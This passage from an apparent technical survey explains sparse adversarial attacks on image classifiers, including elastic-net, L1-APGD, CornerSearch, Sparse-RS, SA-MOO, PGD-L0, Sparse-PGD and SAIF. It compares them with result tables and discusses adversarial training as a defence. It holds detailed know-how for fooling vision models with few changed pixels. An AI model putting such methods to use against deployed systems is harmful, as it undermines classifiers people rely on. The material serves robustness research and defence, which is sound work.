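Here $f$ is Carlini and Wagner's logit loss, and $\beta = 0$ gives their L2 attack. The name comes from a statistical method that uses the same mixture of L1 and L2 to select variables.

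Each step follows the gradient of the other two terms, then applies thresholding for the L1 penalty. A value that differs from the original by $\beta$ or less goes back to the original, and any larger change shrinks by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.05$, changes of 0.30, −0.04 and 0.02 become 0.25, 0 and 0. The attack then clips the result to the valid range. The homotopy attack of Zhu and colleagues, which penalises the count instead, doesn't shrink the entries it keeps.

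On the four-pixel picture, the best perturbation that reaches the boundary changes all four pixels when $\beta$ is below about 0.14. Above that value it leaves pixel 4 unchanged, and above 0.375 it also leaves pixel 3 unchanged. No $\beta$ gives the one-pixel answer, because the attack approaches the L1 solution as $\beta$ grows.

Chen and colleagues compared their attack with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, using random target classes and $\beta = 0.001$. Both attacks always succeeded. The figures below are for the version that keeps the successful picture with the smallest total change.

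| Pictures | Total change, L2 attack | Total change, elastic net | Largest change, L2 attack | Largest change, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 22.5 | 14.1 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet | 232 | 41 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The study measured L1, L2 and L∞ but not the number of changed pixels. The ratio $\|\delta\|_1^2 / \|\delta\|_2^2$ is a rough substitute. It equals $k$ when $k$ values change by the same amount, and it never exceeds the number of changed values. Calculated from the average norms, it is around 108,000 for the L2 attack on ImageNet and 660 for the elastic net. The L1 penalty therefore concentrated the change in far fewer values, but still spread it over hundreds.

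Chen and colleagues also tried to minimise the same sum with Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution, and found that raising $\beta$ hardly reduced the total change. They attribute this to the kink in the L1 norm at zero, but their two methods use $\beta$ on different scales. A standard thresholding step shrinks each change by $\beta$ times the step size, while theirs shrinks it by the full $\beta$. With their initial step size of 0.01, thresholding therefore applies an L1 penalty at least 100 times as strong as the tanh version does at the same $\beta$. Their results fit this difference in scale. For the easiest targets on MNIST, the average total change was 12.8 with thresholding at $\beta = 0.0001$ and 13.0 with the tanh version at $\beta = 0.01$.

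### Sparsity near p = 1 depends on the solver

A fixed-budget attack can also use L1, by allowing any perturbation whose total size stays below a limit. The number of values changed then depends heavily on the algorithm. Croce and Hein's L1-APGD takes gradient steps and returns to the nearest allowed picture after each one. A common L1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, and a value can move by about 0.5 on average, so the theoretically best step changes roughly 24 values. Croce and Hein found that steps changing so few values make slow progress, so L1-APGD starts by changing a fifth of all values at once, about 614, and changes fewer per step later.

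Duhme, Eilers and Jiang varied $p$ from 1 to 2 in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (February 2026). They attacked nine networks, including vision transformers, on four image datasets. For each $p$ they chose the budget that reduced a network's accuracy to a third of its normal level, which made the attacks equally effective. They used L1-APGD for $p = 1$ and, for larger values, AFW, which repeatedly moves towards the allowed point that is best under a linear approximation. AFW does not work at exactly $p = 1$, so they ran it at 1.01 for comparison.

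Duhme and colleagues measured sparsity mainly with the Gini index and the Hoyer measure, which are 0 when all values change equally and close to 1 when only one value changes. Both measures peaked near $p = 1.3$ instead of at $p = 1$, and for adversarially trained networks this peak was their highest value. Tiny changes barely affect either measure, so the peak does not mean that the fewest pixels changed there. They attribute the peak mainly to the switch between algorithms.

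They also found that, for most networks, L1-APGD at $p = 1$ changed more pixels than AFW did at $p = 1.01$, although the two limits are almost identical. L1-APGD's wide early steps may be one cause. Attacks with $p$ near 1 changed a large share of the picture against vision transformers and almost all of it against adversarially trained networks. An L1 limit therefore does not guarantee a sparse perturbation in practice.

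### Capping the largest changes

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (October 2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 budget fixed and capped how far any single colour value could move, tightening the cap in stages from the full range to 2/255. They tested three L1 attacks on six ordinarily trained networks, giving 18 combinations. For each combination, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate.

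A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18 cases. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change fell by a median of 80%. The effective support (the same ratio of squared norms as above) rose by a median of 177%. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures, L1-APGD's success rate fell only from 89% to 85% at a cap of 4/255. An attack that uses its full budget of 20 must change at least 1,275 values under that cap, but could change as few as 20 without it.

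Shirian and colleagues tested whether a capped attack looks more spread out merely because it uses less of its budget. They took each successful capped perturbation from L1-APGD and reran the uncapped attack with the same total change. On ImageNet, the uncapped attack succeeded on 97% of these pictures, with a median effective support of 215 values, compared with 1,770 for the capped attack. Perturbations with the same total and nearly the same success can therefore differ about eightfold in how widely they spread the change. The researchers did not search for the smallest sets of values, so their results do not show how few would have been enough.

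The study also found, as SparseFool had, that an attack works better when it respects the limits during the search than when its result is clipped afterwards. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 16/255, L1-APGD succeeded on 92% of the pictures when it respected the cap throughout the search, but on only 47% when the researchers clipped its finished perturbations. For another attack, FMN, the success rates were 92% and 4%. An attack that applies the cap during the search can make up for the change it loses at some values by changing others.

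On two networks trained to resist small changes to every value, every cap tested reduced L1-APGD's success by more than 5%. After such training, large changes to a few values may be the more effective attack.

The uncapped baselines were not always strong, either. On a vision transformer, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of the pictures without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Any perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed many that would have worked.

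## Searching combinations of extreme pixel values

CornerSearch, a black-box attack that Croce and Hein introduced in 2019, minimises the number of changed pixels directly, rather than using the total change as a substitute. It first measures how changing each pixel alone affects the classifier's output, then tries combinations of the most effective changes. Like the one-pixel attack, it needs only the classifier's outputs, but it considers only extreme colours, in which each channel is either 0 or 1.

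Few black-box attacks at the time measured a change by the number of pixels it altered. Of the 20 that Kaleel Mahmood, Rigel Mahmood and colleagues (2021) surveyed in *Back in Black*, 17 limited the L2 or L∞ size of the change, and only CornerSearch minimised L0.

### Testing every pixel alone

An extreme colour has each of its red, green and blue values at either the minimum or the maximum, which gives eight colours. The first stage changes one pixel at a time and tries all eight colours there, which takes 8,192 trials on a 32 × 32 picture. Greyscale pictures need only black and white, so an MNIST digit takes 1,568 trials. If any trial changes the answer, the attack stops with a one-pixel solution. This stage never tries the colours in between, but it always finds a one-pixel solution if an extreme colour can produce one, whereas differential evolution can miss it.

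If no single pixel is enough, the attack sorts the trials into several ranked lists. For each wrong class $r$, it ranks them by $z_r - z_y$, the lead of that class over the correct one. It also ranks them by the lead of the strongest wrong class, which is the margin with its sign reversed. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so the attack makes ten lists. It measures the effects of full-range changes directly, which avoids the error JSMA makes when it predicts them from derivatives.

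### Sampling combinations

The second stage starts with $k = 2$ and raises $k$ step by step. For each $k$, the attack draws $k$ changes from the top $N$ of a list, applies them all to the original picture and checks the answer. It draws the change at rank $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}$$

With $N = 100$, the first change has a 1.99% probability of being drawn and the last has 0.01%, and the top 29 account for about half of all draws. In their tests on small images, Croce and Hein drew 1,000 combinations from each list and stopped at $k = 50$.

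The draws are independent, so a computer can test many combinations at once. A poor early choice also cannot trap the search, as it can in JSMA or in Carlini and Wagner's removal attack. But the search cannot use a combination that almost works to guide the next draw.

CornerSearch can miss the minimum even for a linear classifier on greyscale pictures, where the best pair of changes is the top two on the list. A thousand draws of two changes have a 54% probability of including that pair. A thousand draws of five changes have only a 0.03% probability of including the top five. CornerSearch's good results therefore suggest that there are usually many sets of changes that alter the classifier's answer.

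### When the ranking misleads

CornerSearch assumes that the changes that work best alone also work well together. This holds exactly for a linear classifier, but it fails in a larger version of the first section's ReLU example, with an all-black picture of 784 pixels and a margin of

$$m(x) = 0.5 - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.005\,(x_3 + x_4 + \dots + x_{102})$$

As before, pixels 1 and 2 change the answer together but have no effect alone. Each of the next hundred pixels lowers the margin by 0.005. With $N = 100$, those hundred fill the list, so the attack never tries pixel 1 or 2. Whitening fifty of the hundred lowers the margin by only 0.25, so the attack fails at every $k$ up to 50, even though two pixels are enough.

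The opposite error can also occur when several pixels rank highly because they all affect the same unit. Once one of them has switched that unit off, changing the others adds nothing.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured nearly additive effects for exchanges of two pixels, which gives the assumption some support. But it took those measurements in the middle of a search and for one exchange at a time, whereas CornerSearch measures every effect on the unaltered picture and may then combine dozens of changes.

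### Pixel counts and running times

Croce and Hein attacked Network in Network classifiers using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also used 89 correctly classified images from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. The table includes the Pointwise Attack, a black-box method that starts with a change that fools the classifier and then removes pixels from that change.

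| Pictures | Attack | Success | Median pixels | Mean pixels | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CornerSearch | 97.38% | 7 | 9.21 | 9.8 s |
| MNIST | Pointwise Attack | 92.35% | 8 | 8.82 | 21 s |
| MNIST | SparseFool | 100% | 12 | 19.44 | 2.5 s |
| CIFAR-10 | CornerSearch | 99.56% | 2 | 2.75 | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Pointwise Attack | 100% | 3 | 4.63 | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10 | SparseFool | 100% | 12 | 16.10 | 1.0 s |
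| Restricted ImageNet | CornerSearch | 93.26% | 50 | 106.7 | 953 s |
| Restricted ImageNet | SparseFool | 100% | 101 | 143.2 | 17 s |

CornerSearch sometimes fails partly because $k$ was limited to 50 on the small pictures and 1,000 on ImageNet. The means leave out the difficult pictures it fails on, which makes the attack look somewhat better than it is, but the medians change little. Chance also has little effect, since ten repetitions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 all gave the same medians.

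The effect of changing so few pixels spreads through the network. On another CIFAR-10 classifier, CornerSearch changed 0.21% of the input values on average, and this altered 19.45% of the values in the last hidden layer.

### Making the changes hard to see

A pixel at an extreme colour usually stands out from its neighbours. One remedy is to cap each value's change at $\epsilon$, which combines an L0 and an L∞ limit. The first stage then tries the eight combinations of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ in the three channels. Croce and Hein used caps of 0.2 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. But the cap is the same everywhere in the picture, and even a small change can be visible in a clear sky.

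Their alternative is the σ-map, which sets a separate limit for each value according to how much the picture varies around it. For channel $j$ of pixel $i$, they take the standard deviation of the value and its two horizontal neighbours, do the same vertically, and compute

$$\sigma_{ij} = \sqrt{\min\{\sigma_{ij}^{(x)}, \sigma_{ij}^{(y)}\}}$$

The altered value must then have the form

$$y_{ij} = (1 + \lambda_i \sigma_{ij})\,x_{ij}, \qquad -\kappa \le \lambda_i \le \kappa$$

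Taking the minimum limits changes along edges. A pixel on a vertical edge may differ sharply from its left and right neighbours, but if it matches the pixels above and below, $\sigma_{ij}$ is zero and the pixel cannot change. All three channels share one $\lambda_i$, so the attack mostly makes a pixel brighter or darker without changing its hue. For greyscale images, the attack uses $x_i + \lambda_i\sigma_i$ instead.

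Suppose a grey pixel of 0.5 has horizontal neighbours of 0.4 and 0.6, and the values vary more in the vertical direction. The smaller standard deviation is then the horizontal one, about 0.08, and its square root is about 0.29. With $\kappa = 0.8$, the value used on MNIST, the pixel can change by up to 0.23. If both horizontal neighbours were also 0.5, it could not change.

Making the changes hard to see requires altering many more pixels. On one ImageNet picture, unrestricted CornerSearch changed 0.04% of the pixels, or about 20. The versions with a uniform cap and with the σ-map each changed 2.7%, or about 1,350, and only the σ-map's changes were hard to see. Croce and Hein support this with example pictures, not tests on people.

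They give no median pixel count for the σ-map attack, but their results at fixed pixel limits also show that the σ-map makes CornerSearch less effective. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, unrestricted CornerSearch left 2.2% of the pictures correctly classified with a limit of 10 pixels, while the σ-map version left 52.4% with a limit of 100. On MNIST, the figures were 9.2% with 15 pixels and 80.4% with 50. A projected-gradient attack from the same paper did better under the σ-map, leaving 27.6% on CIFAR-10 and 49.2% on MNIST, but it always changed as many pixels as the limit allowed, and its changes were easier to see.

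### Swapping pixels at random

The first stage of CornerSearch takes 401,408 trials on an ImageNet picture. This is impractical for an attacker who has to send every trial to someone else's system, so researchers also compare black-box attacks by their number of queries, or evaluations of the classifier. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, dropped the ranking and used random search with a fixed budget of $k$ pixels:

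1. Choose $k$ pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of them to their original colours and give the same number of unused pixels random extreme colours.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the new set if the margin is lower, and otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answer changes or the queries run out.

For targeted attacks, a loss based on the target class replaces the margin. The attack always uses its full budget of $k$ pixels.

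#### How many pixels to swap

The number of swapped pixels falls during the search. At each step it is $\alpha k$, rounded to a whole number of at least 1. For a limit of 10,000 queries, $\alpha$ follows a fixed schedule:

| From query | 0 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting parameter divided by | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |

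The starting parameter is 0.3 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet. With 150 pixels, the search therefore swaps about 22 at a time at first, then 11 from query 50, 6 from query 1,000 and 2 from query 8,000. The schedule scales in proportion for other query limits.

Croce and colleagues also tried keeping the fraction constant. The search still succeeded on most pictures with small fractions but needed more queries, and it succeeded less often with large ones. The starting parameter matters less, since values from 0.1 to 0.4 worked about equally well.

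#### Why keeping improvements works

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a simple model to show how much step 3 contributes. Suppose 50 of a picture's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attack may change 20 pixels. It succeeds only if those 20 include at least 10 helpful pixels, each set to its best colour. Drawing a new random set every time would succeed at most once in about 70 million tries. Swapping one pixel at a time and keeping only improvements takes about 300 steps on average.

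Croce and colleagues prove a related result for a linear classifier whose $d$ inputs are all 0 or 1. The expected number of queries to find $k$ inputs that all belong to the best $m$ is less than

$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k + 2}{m-k}$$

Measuring every input separately would take $d$ queries. With $d = 150{,}528$ (the number of colour values in an ImageNet picture) and $k = 150$, the bound falls below $d$ once $m$ exceeds about 1,200, and at $m = 10{,}000$ it is about 16,000 queries. The search can use fewer queries because it accepts good inputs, not only the best ones.

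Both results assume that the effects of individual pixels add up. In the 784-pixel example, including only one of pixels 1 and 2 in the set does not lower the margin, so the acceptance rule cannot lead the search towards the pair. A random set of 50 pixels contains both in white about once in 1,000 draws, so the search can still find the pair by chance, whereas CornerSearch never does.

#### Query counts and success rates

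Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on two ordinary ImageNet networks, with a limit of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. The query figures include failed attempts.

| Goal | Pixels | Network | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 50 | VGG-16 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| Any wrong class | 50 | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
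| Any wrong class | 150 | VGG-16 | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| Any wrong class | 150 | ResNet-50 | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| Random target | 150 | VGG-16 | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 |
| Random target | 150 | ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

The means are far above the medians because a few difficult pictures take most of the queries. With 150 pixels on VGG-16, half the pictures needed no more than 25 queries, so the search had barely begun to refine its random set when it succeeded on them.

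When Sparse-RS could change up to 50 pixels per picture, VGG-16 misclassified 98.2% of pictures, including those it already got wrong. With CornerSearch the figure was 82.0%, even though that attack used about 600,000 queries per picture. CornerSearch was run on only 100 pictures because it takes so much computation, and it is designed to minimise the number of changed pixels, not to make the best use of a fixed number. When the limit was 50 colour values instead of 50 pixels, the figure for Sparse-RS fell to 92.8%.

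Sparse-RS is also useful when obtaining a model's gradients is possible but takes too much computation. Two MNIST classifiers, ABS and Binary ABS, run a long optimisation for every prediction and had proved fairly robust in earlier tests. With a budget of 12 pixels, CornerSearch raised their error rates to 29% and 28%, and Sparse-RS to 55% and 51%.

#### Where random search falls short

Random search is slow when gradients would point to good pixels. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS is much less effective with few queries, and that its success rate is still rising after 10,000 queries. If the attack fails on an image after 10,000 queries, a longer run may therefore still succeed.

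*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested Sparse-RS in November 2026 with a limit of 20 pixels and 10,000 queries. On nine CIFAR-10 models hardened against L2 or L∞ attacks, Sparse-RS left 5.8% to 18.2% of the pictures correctly classified. The paper's own attack keeps the acceptance rule of Sparse-RS but uses gradients to propose the swaps. The two attacks differed most on a hardened ImageNet vision transformer when the limit was 100 pixels. Sparse-RS left 34.0% of the pictures correctly classified, and the paper's attack left 14.5%.

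Defenders can also exploit an attack's reliance on comparing margins from different queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) evaluates a defence that multiplies the logits by a random factor. This preserves the answer, but if the factor varies between queries, a worse set of pixels can look like an improvement. The paper reports that the defence worked better than other randomised defences against BruSLeAttack, a newer query-efficient sparse attack by Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024).

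When a classifier returns only a label, an attack has no margins to compare. *RLGPA* (2026) presents an attack for this setting that starts from a change that already fools the classifier, then reduces the number of pixels changed.

### Pixel count and size as separate objectives

Sparse-RS pushes every chosen pixel to an extreme and stops at the first success, so it often changes more than it needs to. Multi-objective optimisation instead pursues several goals at once without assigning them relative weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The candidates that no other dominates form the Pareto front, a set of possible trade-offs between the goals.

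*Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) used evolutionary search to minimise both the number of changed pixels and the L1 size of the change, subject to a limit on the classifier's confidence in the original class. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) made this confidence a third objective and measured the size of the change with L2.

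In *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Williams and Li (2023) also start with three goals: the attack's loss, the number of changed pixels and the L2 size of the change. They allow each colour value to change only by −1, 0 or 1 before clipping to the valid range. The squared L2 size before clipping therefore equals the number of changed colour values, so they drop the pixel count as a separate goal. However, changing fewer colour values does not always mean changing fewer pixels.

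Their attack, SA-MOO, replaces the usual definition of dominance with three rules:

- A candidate that changes the answer beats one that does not.
- If both change the answer, the one with the smaller L2 size wins.
- If neither does, the one with the lower loss wins.

Apart from ties, these rules put all candidates in a single order, so no trade-offs remain. The attack first searches for any change that alters the classifier's answer, then uses its remaining queries to shrink that change.

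SA-MOO keeps two candidates, exchanges pixels between them and applies random swaps like those of Sparse-RS. Leaving out the exchange made no difference to the success rates. Each of a new pixel's three colour channels has a 30% chance of staying unchanged, so only 2.7% of the pixels swapped in are completely unchanged. These pixels bring the number of changed pixels below the starting budget.

Williams and Li compared SA-MOO with a version of it that uses the ordinary dominance rule, and with Sparse-RS adapted to their three rules. The results below are for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with 24 pixels and 1,000 queries.

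| Attack | Untargeted success | Pixels changed | Targeted success | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MOO | 84.4% | 15.0 | 44.2% | 18.4 |
| SA-MOO, ordinary dominance | 82.5% | 19.6 | 8.6% | 23.5 |
| Adapted Sparse-RS | 83.5% | 21.1 | 44.2% | 21.2 |

The ordinary rule probably fails on targeted attacks because no larger change can dominate a smaller one, even if the smaller one achieves nothing. Since the search keeps only two candidates, these small, ineffective changes can displace ones that are closer to success.

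The L2 sizes in the paper are probably squared lengths. SA-MOO's untargeted average is 8.0, but changing 15 colour pixels within the valid range cannot give a length above $\sqrt{45}$, or about 6.7. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, with 150 pixels and 5,000 queries, SA-MOO had a much smaller advantage in pixel count, changing 130.6 on average compared with 134.4 for the adapted Sparse-RS.

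## Separating which pixels from what values in Sparse-PGD

Random search doesn't use the gradient even when the attacker has it, but projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack on image classifiers, does. At each step, PGD changes the picture in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, usually −ln of the confidence in the correct class. It then moves to the nearest picture within the attack's limit, a step called projection. Under an L0 limit, the projection is easy to compute, but the search tends to get stuck.

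### Projecting onto a pixel limit

Croce and Hein adapted PGD to a limit of $k$ pixels. Their attack, PGD-L0, repeats

$$y = x^{(t)} + \eta \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad x^{(t+1)} = P_k(y)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ sets the length of the step. $P_k(y)$ is the picture closest to $y$ that differs from the original $x$ in at most $k$ pixels and stays within the valid range.

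To find that picture, consider one pixel at a time. The attack can restore the pixel to its original colour, which leaves a squared distance of $\sum_c (y_{ic} - x_{ic})^2$ to $y$. Or it can keep the change and clip it to the valid range, giving values $z_{ic}$ and a squared distance of $\sum_c (y_{ic} - z_{ic})^2$. Keeping the pixel therefore saves

$$\phi_i = \sum_c (y_{ic} - x_{ic})^2 - \sum_c (y_{ic} - z_{ic})^2$$

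The total distance is a sum over pixels, so the best choice is to keep the $k$ pixels with the largest savings and restore the rest.

Clipping can reverse the ranking by size. Suppose a step moves one grey pixel from 0.9 to 1.6 and another from 0.2 to 0.7. The first move is longer, but clipping stops it at 1, so keeping it reduces the squared distance by only 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13. Keeping the second move, which needs no clipping, reduces it by 0.25.

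If the step would move a single value by $s$ and clipping reduces the move to $r$, the saving is $r(2s - r)$. When $s$ is much larger than the room available, $r$ equals that room and the saving is roughly $2sr$. In the first step $s$ is proportional to the gradient, so a long step ranks pixels by gradient times room to move, which is the correct ranking for a linear classifier. A step short enough to need no clipping ranks them by gradient alone.

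### Why the search keeps its first pixels

The projection resets every pixel outside the chosen set to its original colour. Those pixels start over at the next step, while the chosen pixels accumulate their changes.

The four-pixel picture from the first section shows the effect. With a limit of one pixel and $\eta = 0.65$, the first step proposes moves of −0.3, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.05. The attack keeps pixel 1 because its saving is the largest, at 0.09 against 0.04 for pixel 2. At the second step, the proposed total move is −0.6 for pixel 1 and again +0.2 for pixel 2, so the savings are 0.32 and 0.04. Pixel 1 goes black, the score stays at 0.3, and the attack fails, although changing pixel 2 alone could have changed the answer. Once pixel 1 is black, pixel 2 can replace it only if a single step proposes moving pixel 2 by more than 2, which is twice the distance from black to white.

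With $\eta = 6.5$, the first step would have chosen pixel 2. But a long step relies on the gradient at its starting point, which may differ from the gradient where the step ends.

The same trade-off appears in the general theory of optimisation under a limit on nonzero entries, where the method is known as iterative hard thresholding. In *Probabilistic Iterative Hard Thresholding for Sparse Learning*, Bergamaschi, Cristofari and colleagues (2024) give the example of minimising a function of two variables, only one of which may be nonzero, starting from the point (0, 1), where the gradient is (−4, 0). No small allowed move improves the function, because the first entry can become nonzero only if the second drops to zero. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ leads to $(4\alpha, 1)$, and thresholding keeps only the larger entry, so the support changes only if $\alpha$ is above 1/4. However, the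 method is guaranteed to stay at the best solution only if $\alpha$ is below $1/L$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change, so a step long enough to leave a poor support may also leave the best one.

Croce and Hein ran PGD-L0 for 20 steps with ten random restarts. On MNIST, it was the strongest attack they tested for limits of four pixels or more. It did worse on larger pictures. With a limit of 100 pixels on Restricted ImageNet, it succeeded on 39.3% of the pictures, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch.

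### A mask and a full set of values

Sparse-PGD, by Zhong and Liu, keeps a record of the pixels it is not currently changing. It writes the perturbation as a product:

$$\delta = m \odot p$$

The mask $m$ has one entry per pixel, 1 for the $k$ pixels that change and 0 for the rest. Each entry applies to all three of the pixel's colour channels. The array $p$ holds a proposed change for every colour value in the picture, including those in pixels where $m$ is 0.

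Small steps cannot update a mask of zeros and ones, so the attack also gives each pixel a continuous score $\tilde m_i$. After drawing the scores and the values at random, it repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the altered picture $x + m \odot p$.
2. Move the values in $p$ by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip them to the valid range.
3. Move the scores along their own gradient.
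4. Set the mask to 1 for the $k$ pixels with the highest scores.
5. Stop if the answer has changed. If the mask has stayed the same for three steps in a row, draw new random scores.

Step 4 has no useful derivative, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the mask as it was. For step 3 the attack therefore calculates as if the mask were $\sigma(\tilde m)$, where σ is the sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for pixel $i$'s score is then

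$$\sigma'(\tilde m_i) \sum_c g_{ic}\, p_{ic}$$

The sum multiplies slopes by stored changes, so it predicts how much the loss would rise if the pixel took on its stored colour. On the four-pixel picture, once the stored changes reach their limits, the sums are 1.2, 1.6, 0.5 and 0.25, the same as in the ranking by weight times room. Pixel 2's sum grows fastest and eventually overtakes pixel 1's. In PGD-L0, pixel 2 never overtook pixel 1 because the method erased pixel 2's change at every step.

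The prediction still uses a derivative to estimate the effect of a change that may span a pixel's full range, so it is subject to the same errors as JSMA. If those errors produce a poor mask, random scores give the attack another chance.

#### Projected and unprojected gradients

The attack has two versions, which differ in step 2. The projected version multiplies the gradient by the mask, so only the $k$ selected pixels update their values. The other pixels keep their random starting values. If pixel 2 in the example started with a darker colour, its score would fall, because darkening that pixel raises the correct class's score.

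The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by $\sigma(\tilde m)$ instead. Since σ is always positive and the step uses only the gradient's sign, this multiplication doesn't affect the update, and the step changes the proposed colour of every pixel. Pixels outside the mask therefore already have sensible proposed colours if the mask later selects them. However, their gradients come from an image in which those pixels still have their original colours.

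Zhong and Liu describe the projected version as better at refining a set of pixels and the unprojected one as better at exploring, and they run both.

#### What each part contributes

Zhong and Liu added the parts of the attack one at a time, letting it change 20 pixels per picture against a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist L1 attacks. PGD-L0 without restarts left 49.4% of the pictures correctly classified. Splitting the perturbation into a mask and values, without continuous scores, weakened the attack and left 58.0%. Adding the scores reduced this to 33.9%, and redrawing them when the mask stalled reduced it to 18.1%. The benefit therefore comes from the scores and the restarts rather than from the split. Waiting ten steps before a restart instead of one made almost no difference.

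### SAIF's partial masks

The idea of a separate mask came from an earlier attack, *SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022). Each entry in its mask can take any value between 0 and 1, and the entries must sum to at most $k$, which relaxes the limit on the pixel count. The mask has an entry for every colour value, not for every pixel. A second limit caps the size of each change.

SAIF uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which moves part of the way towards the allowed point that looks best under a linear approximation. For the mask, that point has ones at the $k$ colour values with the most promising gradients and zeros elsewhere. For the changes, it has every value at the cap, up or down. At step $t$ the attack moves both by a fraction

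$$\eta_t = \frac{1}{2^{r_t}\sqrt{t+1}}$$

of the distance, raising $r_t$ until the loss improves. No projection is necessary, because both limits are convex.

A sum of at most $k$ does not ensure that at most $k$ entries are nonzero, though. If $k = 1$ and the mask moves halfway from (1, 0) to (0, 1), it becomes (0.5, 0.5), which still sums to 1 but has two nonzero entries. Sparse-PGD uses a mask of zeros and ones at every step, so it never changes more than $k$ pixels.

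On Inception v3 with ImageNet pictures and random target classes, SAIF succeeded on 56% of the pictures when it could change 100 colour values and on all of them when it could change 600. GreedyFool succeeded on 0.4% and 19%, and the homotopy attack on 0% and 91%. The homotopy results look unreliable. That attack failed on every ResNet-50 picture at every limit, and with 100 values on Inception v3 it succeeded more often with a cap on the size of each change (9%) than without one (0%), although removing a cap can only add options.

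### Results on ordinary and hardened models

Zhong and Liu gave each attack up to 10,000 steps and 20 pixels on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each model still classified correctly. The last column is for Sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD, which counts a picture as misclassified if any of the three attacks succeeds.

| Attack used in training | PGD-L0 | SAIF | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Combined |
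|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 21.4 | 42.7 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| L2 | 17.2 | 48.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| L1 | 39.8 | 55.6 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| PGD-L0, with TRADES | 61.1 | 67.9 | 27.3 | 37.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Sparse-PGD | 78.0 | 76.6 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| Sparse-PGD, with TRADES | 86.1 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

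Sparse-PGD was the strongest white-box attack throughout. It also beat random search on the models trained against L1 and L2 attacks, but did far worse than random search on the models trained against sparse attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking.

Sparse-PGD's main practical advantage is speed. On the L∞-trained model in the table, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS both eventually fooled about 91% of the pictures, but successful runs took an average of 274 steps with Sparse-PGD and 691 with Sparse-RS. Each Sparse-PGD step takes more computation, however, because it computes a gradient.

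### Training against sparse attacks

Adversarial training runs an attack on every batch of training pictures, so it needs an attack that works within a few steps. Croce and Hein used PGD-L0 to train the first models this way for L0 limits. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 10 pixels, their model still classified 46.0% of the pictures correctly under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 2.2% for an ordinary model.

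Better attacks defeated much of this robustness. Zhong and Liu trained a model with the same settings. When the attacks could change 10 pixels, PGD-L0 failed on 66.1% of the pictures, while the combined attack failed on only 15.1%. The model had mostly learned to resist the search used in its training.

Training with 20 steps of Sparse-PGD did better, as the table shows, but only with some adjustments. Zhong and Liu found that training with a larger budget than the one used for testing helped. Accuracy under the combined attack was 34.0% when the training budget equalled the test budget of 20 pixels, 61.7% at six times that budget, and 55.5% at ten times. Choosing the projected or unprojected gradient at random for each batch also helped, as using only one of them gave 41.5% or 39.4%. These figures are for the version with TRADES.

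### Why fast training collapses

Running 20 attack steps per batch is slow. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried a single step in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. Accuracy under the combined attack fell from 36.2% to 0.0% with plain adversarial training and from 61.7% to 31.0% with TRADES.

The failure in plain training is an example of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the quick attack used in training but not stronger ones. During training, the model classified attacked pictures more accurately than unaltered ones.

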